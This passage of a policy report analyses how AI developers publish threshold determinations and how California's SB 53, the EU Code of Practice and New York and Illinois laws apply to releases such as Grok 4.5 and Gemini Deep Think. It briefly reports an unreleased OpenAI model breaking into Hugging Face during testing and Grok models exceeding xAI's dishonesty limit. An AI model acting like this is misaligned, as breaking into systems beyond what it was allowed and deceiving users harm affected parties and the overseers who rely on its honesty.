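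Google faced a similar complaint the same month. It had promised in writing to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. It then released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Because of the written promise, The Midas Project could ask Google specifically about new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

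Publishing rules and threshold determinations doesn't guarantee that a company will follow its rules. In both cases, the company had already released the model, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe

A published claim that a model is below a threshold can do harm if it is wrong, because people may skip precautions they should take. When a company publishes nothing, people at least know that the question is open. The danger of a wrong claim is greater if companies have a reason to conclude that their models are below the threshold.

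Karnofsky gives an unusually frank account of that reason. He helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and began working full-time on Anthropic's in January 2025. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of its next higher thresholds, it would have to meet security standards that he thought it could not reach in time without pausing or drastically slowing its work. He expected such a pause or slowdown to damage the company badly and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

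Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He isn't neutral, since he was defending a revision that he had led and that removed the requirement to pause. Still, his account of the pressure is credible because it casts doubt on his own employer's determinations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

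OpenAI's o3 verdict deserves less weight than the same verdict from an independent body. The evidence was close, a High verdict could have delayed an important product, and the people deciding worked for the company selling it. This doesn't show that OpenAI skewed the verdict, and a High finding would have required only safeguards before release, not a halt to development.

How much less depends on how often companies with bad results publish false verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical releases with invented rates, developers test 500 models that are below the threshold and 200 that are at or above it. They publish a correct "below" verdict for 450 of the 500. For the 200 with bad results, they stay silent about half and publish something about the other half.

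| What developers with bad results do | False "below" verdicts | Chance that a model declared "below" is at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stay silent, 100 tell the truth | 0 | 0% |
| 100 stay silent, 50 tell the truth, 50 publish a false verdict | 50 | 10% |
| 100 stay silent, 100 publish a false verdict | 100 | 18% |
| All 200 publish a false verdict | 200 | 31% |

(The table leaves out the few untested models whose developers publish something.)

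In the first three rows, a published verdict is much more reassuring than silence, after which the chance of danger is 42 percent. In the last row, a verdict provides no reassurance, because the chance was already 29 percent before the developer said anything. Silence would then be slightly reassuring, lowering the chance to 24 percent, because no developer with a bad result would stay silent.

The last row is an extreme case, and published evidence makes it less likely, because it is harder for a company to publish scores, human comparisons and a threshold that all fit a false verdict than to write one false sentence. A statement that only said o3 was "below High" would have deserved much less trust than the full system card.

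Companies don't always give in to the pressure that Karnofsky describes, and sometimes publish verdicts that hurt them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, declared that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already paused training for about two weeks. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time because another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

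### Does publishing attract more criticism?

Stein-Perlman wrote in July 2025 that he publishes very little criticism of xAI and Meta because they do much less for him to write about than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. He said they do less because they are worse. If other critics work the same way, a company can avoid a lot of detailed criticism by disclosing nothing.

The reaction to Grok 4 only partly supports this. The press and researchers at rival companies criticized xAI's silence promptly and harshly. But the case is unusual, because Grok 4 was one of the most capable models in the world and journalists were already looking for problems after the "MechaHitler" episode.

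The criticism also became more detailed once xAI published a model card on August 20. In July critics had essentially one complaint, that there was no documentation. Afterward they could object that the cyber tester was unnamed, that the test for loss of control was weak, and that models had exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty.

Google's experience supports the same conclusion. When British parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind to complain in August 2025, the company had already published a determination for all seven of its thresholds. They may have chosen Google DeepMind for other reasons, since it is based in London and seemed to have delivered less than it had promised the British government.

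A company that publishes probably faces a larger number of specific complaints, while a silent one faces fewer but more basic ones. It is unclear whether either kind reduces sales much. Scorecards reduce the imbalance by grading every company on the same questions and counting a blank as a failure, as the Future of Life Institute did when it gave xAI zero for risk assessment. Critics who review only what companies publish can help by saying, as Stein-Perlman did, that the companies they leave out are worse.

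### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

One company's silence can also affect the rules other companies follow. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to change the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system at High or Critical "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI reasons that such a system would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

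OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on April 16, the day OpenAI released o3. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's carelessness as a reason to relax its own safeguards. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but it still lets OpenAI's safeguards fall almost to a rival's level.

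If OpenAI had wanted to use the clause because of Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have needed to show that Grok 4 was at High by OpenAI's standard, even though xAI had published no biology scores. OpenAI could have tested the public version, but a refusal wouldn't have shown whether the model lacked the knowledge. OpenAI would also have needed to show that xAI's safeguards were weaker. Outsiders can easily show that a model fails to refuse, but they can't see whether a company monitors its users or bans suspicious accounts. Without that information, OpenAI could not have estimated how much danger Grok 4 had added or proved that its own protections remained stronger.

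The clause is therefore hard to use honestly when a rival publishes nothing, which helps by making it difficult for OpenAI to cite Grok as a reason to weaken its safeguards. However, another provision in the framework requires neither rigorous confirmation nor a public announcement. Under it, the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient partly by considering the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards. If a rival publishes nothing, the group could take that as a sign of weak safeguards and quietly accept a lower standard for OpenAI.

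These terms are from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, says the company was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The idea of an exception for rivals' behaviour is as old as the frameworks. Under METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, a company could keep building more powerful models if others were doing so dangerously and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The company would have to tell its employees, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic also warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

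Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026 and no longer commits the company to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now lists the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry separately from those it plans to adopt itself.

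*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to its policy. A published commitment offers limited protection, since outsiders can complain when a company changes it but can't stop the change.

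In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports on whether its models have crossed the industry-wide thresholds. It must acknowledge a significant risk from its own models even if competitors' models make its contribution relatively small. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because an unwelcome finding no longer forces a pause. That is plausible, but a finding that triggers no action also protects people less. The reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release, although Anthropic will publish an additional discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model.

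Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to match it but not a delay.

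Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know which situation applies. Its two promises to delay depend on good evidence about all relevant competitors, so one silent company can prevent either from taking effect. If a developer releases a powerful model the way xAI released Grok 4, Anthropic may be unable to establish that it has a clear lead or that its competitors are safe, and these provisions would then not firmly commit it to wait. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy on April 2, 2026.

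## Do the laws in force since 2026 require a determination at release?

California now requires the largest developers to publish some of the information that xAI withheld when it launched Grok 4. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. By the day a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't explicitly list a threshold determination among what developers must publish, though there is a good argument that it requires one anyway. The European Union requires a fuller justification, but developers send it to officials and may publish little of it.

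### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the bill's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

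A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and applies thresholds for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

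The release report is due before or at the same time as the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It must contain basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
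- any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even the maximum does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which is valued at $730 billion. That seems right about the penalty alone, but a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force a company to defend its conduct in court.

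### Scores without a verdict

Suppose a developer published a model card like Grok 4's on launch day, with test scores but no statement about whether the model met the company's own limits.

The developer could defend the card by noting that the list of required summaries doesn't mention a determination. A table of scores is a summary of results in the ordinary sense. The law also encourages developers to match the industry's best practices but does not require it.

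A critic could answer that the law requires companies to give the results of the particular assessments they carry out under their frameworks. Those assessments are meant to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so their result is a finding on whether it does, and a virology score is only evidence for that finding. The California Legislature also found that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and instructed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes."

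The critic has the better argument when a company has made a determination but not published it, because the company is withholding its main finding. The argument is weaker against a company whose framework has no clear thresholds, since that company could truthfully reply that its assessment produced only scores.

A company can also create this duty by promising in its California framework to publish a determination for each model, because the Attorney General can enforce that promise. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes that framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

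SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's determination on o3 would probably have qualified for the exemption, since the company published its evidence and its doubts. An honest developer therefore faces little legal risk from publishing a determination that others may dispute.

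### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. Companies have had to comply since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. A company can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter.

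Before a signatory puts a covered model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report describing the model, its risks, its safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. It must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. This amounts to a determination with reasons, which is more than California requires. But the signatory has to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Office without telling the public any more than it knew about Grok 4 in July 2025.

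The Code also addresses the late outside testing seen in 2025. Signatories should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is about as safe as an existing model, or safer. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release.

Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act still applies to it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes EU guidelines under which companies that haven't signed should explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

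New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and largely copy California's requirement for a release report. New York will require a more detailed framework, and starting in 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The table draws on METR's summary of the four sets of rules, updated in July 2026.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get | Start |
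|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and results, by release | Confidential summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | January 1, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the model report, only where necessary | Full model report with a justification, before release | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
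| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Much the same, plus the redacted audit | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed its framework and published its reports, but not whether its models are safe. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that an audit is worth little if the framework requires little, and predicts that Anthropic would easily pass an audit based on its compliance framework. Still, an auditor would have caught a missing report or a model that exceeded its developer's own limit, and xAI had both problems in 2025.

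These state laws may not last. On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### The 2025 releases under California's law

SB 53 doesn't reach back to 2025, but applying it to that year's releases shows which excuses would still work.

Calling a release "experimental" mostly would not exempt it. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The only exception is access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, which clearly covers an outside laboratory testing an unreleased system. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been due on March 25, because paying subscribers had the model from the first day and their main purpose was to use it. Google could try to claim the exception, because it said it used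 experimental releases to collect feedback. OpenAI's limited launch of Deep Research would also count as a deployment, since the law sets no minimum number of users.

A model could still be exempt in California as "not a frontier model," but the test is how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI excused GPT-4.1 by comparing it with its own stronger models, which is irrelevant under that test. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needs a report even if its developer already sells a better one, while a model below that figure doesn't need one, however capable it is at virology. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model like GPT-4.1 is covered. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify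 who is covered.

Llama 4 shows what the compute test can miss. By Meta's figures, the Scout model uses 17 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 40 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text and other data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 4 percent of California's threshold. Meta would have owed no report for Scout, despite its open weights.

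The releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4 would have been the clearest violations. Both models were probably above the compute threshold, given the computing power that xAI advertised for Grok 3. If xAI also met the revenue test, it would have had to publish a full report on the day it launched each model, but it published none on either day. Its draft framework would also have violated the law, which requires a framework that covers a developer's frontier models, because xAI had exempted those already in development.

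Grok Code Fast 1 would have raised a different problem, because it exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty. If the law covered a model of that size, the Attorney General could have sued xAI for failing to comply with its framework. xAI could have cited the framework's clause allowing benefits to outweigh a bad test result, but it would have had to explain why it hadn't cited the clause at the time.

### xAI dropped its limits before Grok 4.5

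xAI kept its two numerical limits in the framework of December 30, 2025, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. Two days later the law took effect, and the limits became enforceable.

The card for Grok 4.20 is dated April 7, 2026, and xAI wrote in it that the model was already available in its consumer apps. xAI left out the release date, which California requires in a report, so readers can't tell from the card whether it was late, or by how much. On a modified version of MASK, Grok 4.20 had a dishonesty rate of 27 percent, well within the limit. xAI ran this test only on the single-agent version, because in the multi-agent version the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents.

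xAI did not state that Grok 4.20 had met either limit. It wrote that it had released the model with safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold", without identifying the threshold. On hacking, it argued that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the current frontier and so did not substantially increase the risk. That is a reasonable point about how much danger one more model adds, but it doesn't answer whether the model is dangerous, and every company that trails the leader could use it.

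xAI's new framework, which took effect on June 30, omits both limits. It is stricter in some ways. xAI calls its evaluations "a precondition for release", says it will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and has removed the clause about benefits outweighing a bad result. But the framework doesn't give a score or finding that would make a risk unacceptable, and it mentions "risk tiers" without describing them.

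The EU's Code may partly explain the change, since xAI took much of its new terminology from it and signatories can give the AI Office details that they don't publish. California's law, however, requires companies to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks. Removing xAI's only two numerical limits looks like a material change, in which case the justification was due by July 30. The framework doesn't contain one, though xAI may have published it separately.

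### The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, reportedly launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, without a card. xAI dated the first version of the card July 14, and a revised version followed on July 20. If the reported launch date is right, the report was at least six days late under SB 53. That is a big improvement on the six weeks for Grok 4, but the law allows no delay. xAI was still keeping Grok 4.5 out of its consumer apps when it wrote the card, which doesn't help its case, because developers and users of the coding tool Cursor already had access.

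| Model | Release date | Card | Verdict in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Not given; public by April 7 | April 7 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | Reportedly July 8 | July 14, revised July 20 | "Sub-threshold" knowledge of biology and chemistry; threshold not identified |
| Grok 4.6 | Not given | August 12, revised August 17 | Below the framework's thresholds for the same kind of knowledge; no values given |

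The Grok 4.5 card contains something close to a determination. xAI described the model's potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". It did not say which threshold it meant or connect this assessment to its framework.

xAI's conclusion that Grok 4.5 is below the threshold is surprising given the model's scores. xAI had already conceded that Grok 4 was better than human experts at biology, and Grok 4.5 scored higher, with 65.5 percent on the virology test, nearly three times the experts' average. If that score is below the threshold, the threshold must be far above expert level on this test, and xAI hasn't explained why. xAI added that the results indicate limited help for "an already-trained actor", but this doesn't address novices, the main focus of OpenAI's High threshold.

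The two versions of the card also differ on how xAI ran the WMDP biology and chemistry tests. On July 14, xAI wrote that it had run them with safeguards on. Six days later, it published the same scores under a statement that the tests in that section ran without safeguards unless otherwise noted. If the earlier description was right, refusals may have lowered the scores and made the model look less knowledgeable than it is.

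xAI did not say whether Grok 4.5's hacking ability had reached a level the company considers dangerous, although its view of the danger had changed. In December, xAI relied on outside tests that had put its models below a human professional. In June, it wrote that frontier models could already provide "meaningful uplift" in cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 then scored 80.4 percent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, close to the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. xAI wrote that this ability was most useful to defenders.

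Grok 4.5 would probably have met both of the limits that xAI had just dropped. Its dishonesty rate was far below the old limit on the modified MASK test, which xAI now calls "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Its rate of failing to refuse dangerous biology and chemistry questions was also below the old limit of 5 percent, although xAI may have used a different set of questions. xAI could therefore probably have released the model without removing the limits. If it had kept them, it could have published two checkable determinations in a couple of sentences.

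xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model scored below the safety thresholds in the company's framework for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. This has the form of a threshold determination and is more than xAI had published for any earlier Grok. But outsiders can't check it, because neither the December nor the June framework contains a threshold for knowledge, and the December limit on biology and chemistry applied only to safeguards. The card also reports that outside evaluators tested an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and corroborated xAI's findings on hacking, but it again gives no verdict on that risk.

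As a signatory of the EU Code, xAI should have sent the AI Office a report on each of these models before putting it on the European market. The public generally can't see those reports. The AI Office could not yet impose penalties when Grok 4.5 came out in July, but it could by the time xAI published the Grok 4.6 card.

### Was Google's Deep Think update a new model?

On February 12, 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Google released the Gemini 3 Deep Think update that is the subject of The Midas Project's complaint. Google said the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but The Midas Project suspected it already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got its own card a week later.

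If that suspicion is right, Google was required to publish a report on February 12 and did so seven days late. But the suspicion is based on timing and a large jump in one score, and Google's account could still be accurate.

If Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, it needed its own report only if Google had "substantially modified" the model. SB 53 largely lets developers decide this, but they must explain in their frameworks how they do so. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and Deep Think's jump on the reasoning test seems material by ordinary standards. Google could fairly say that the same model had simply spent longer on each problem, but that would be a poor reason to skip the report, because risk depends on what the product can do.

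In answer to a critic's question, Google later said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was "safe to launch". That is a kind of verdict, but Google didn't name a threshold or give any results.

### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project has also used SB 53 against OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 14 that the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The Attorney General can now sue a company for breaking such a commitment if it is part of the company's framework, whereas in 2025 a complaint like this could only embarrass the company.

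No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026 for Grok 4.5, Deep Think or any other release, although the state could be investigating without announcing it. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the state relied on SB 53. The law is still new, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

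A late card is the easiest violation to prove, because the Attorney General needs only the dates of the model's release and the card's publication. Proving that a company skipped a test or left out an unwelcome result is much harder, and the state may depend on employees to report it. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who report a suspected violation, if those staff are responsible for managing the most serious risks.
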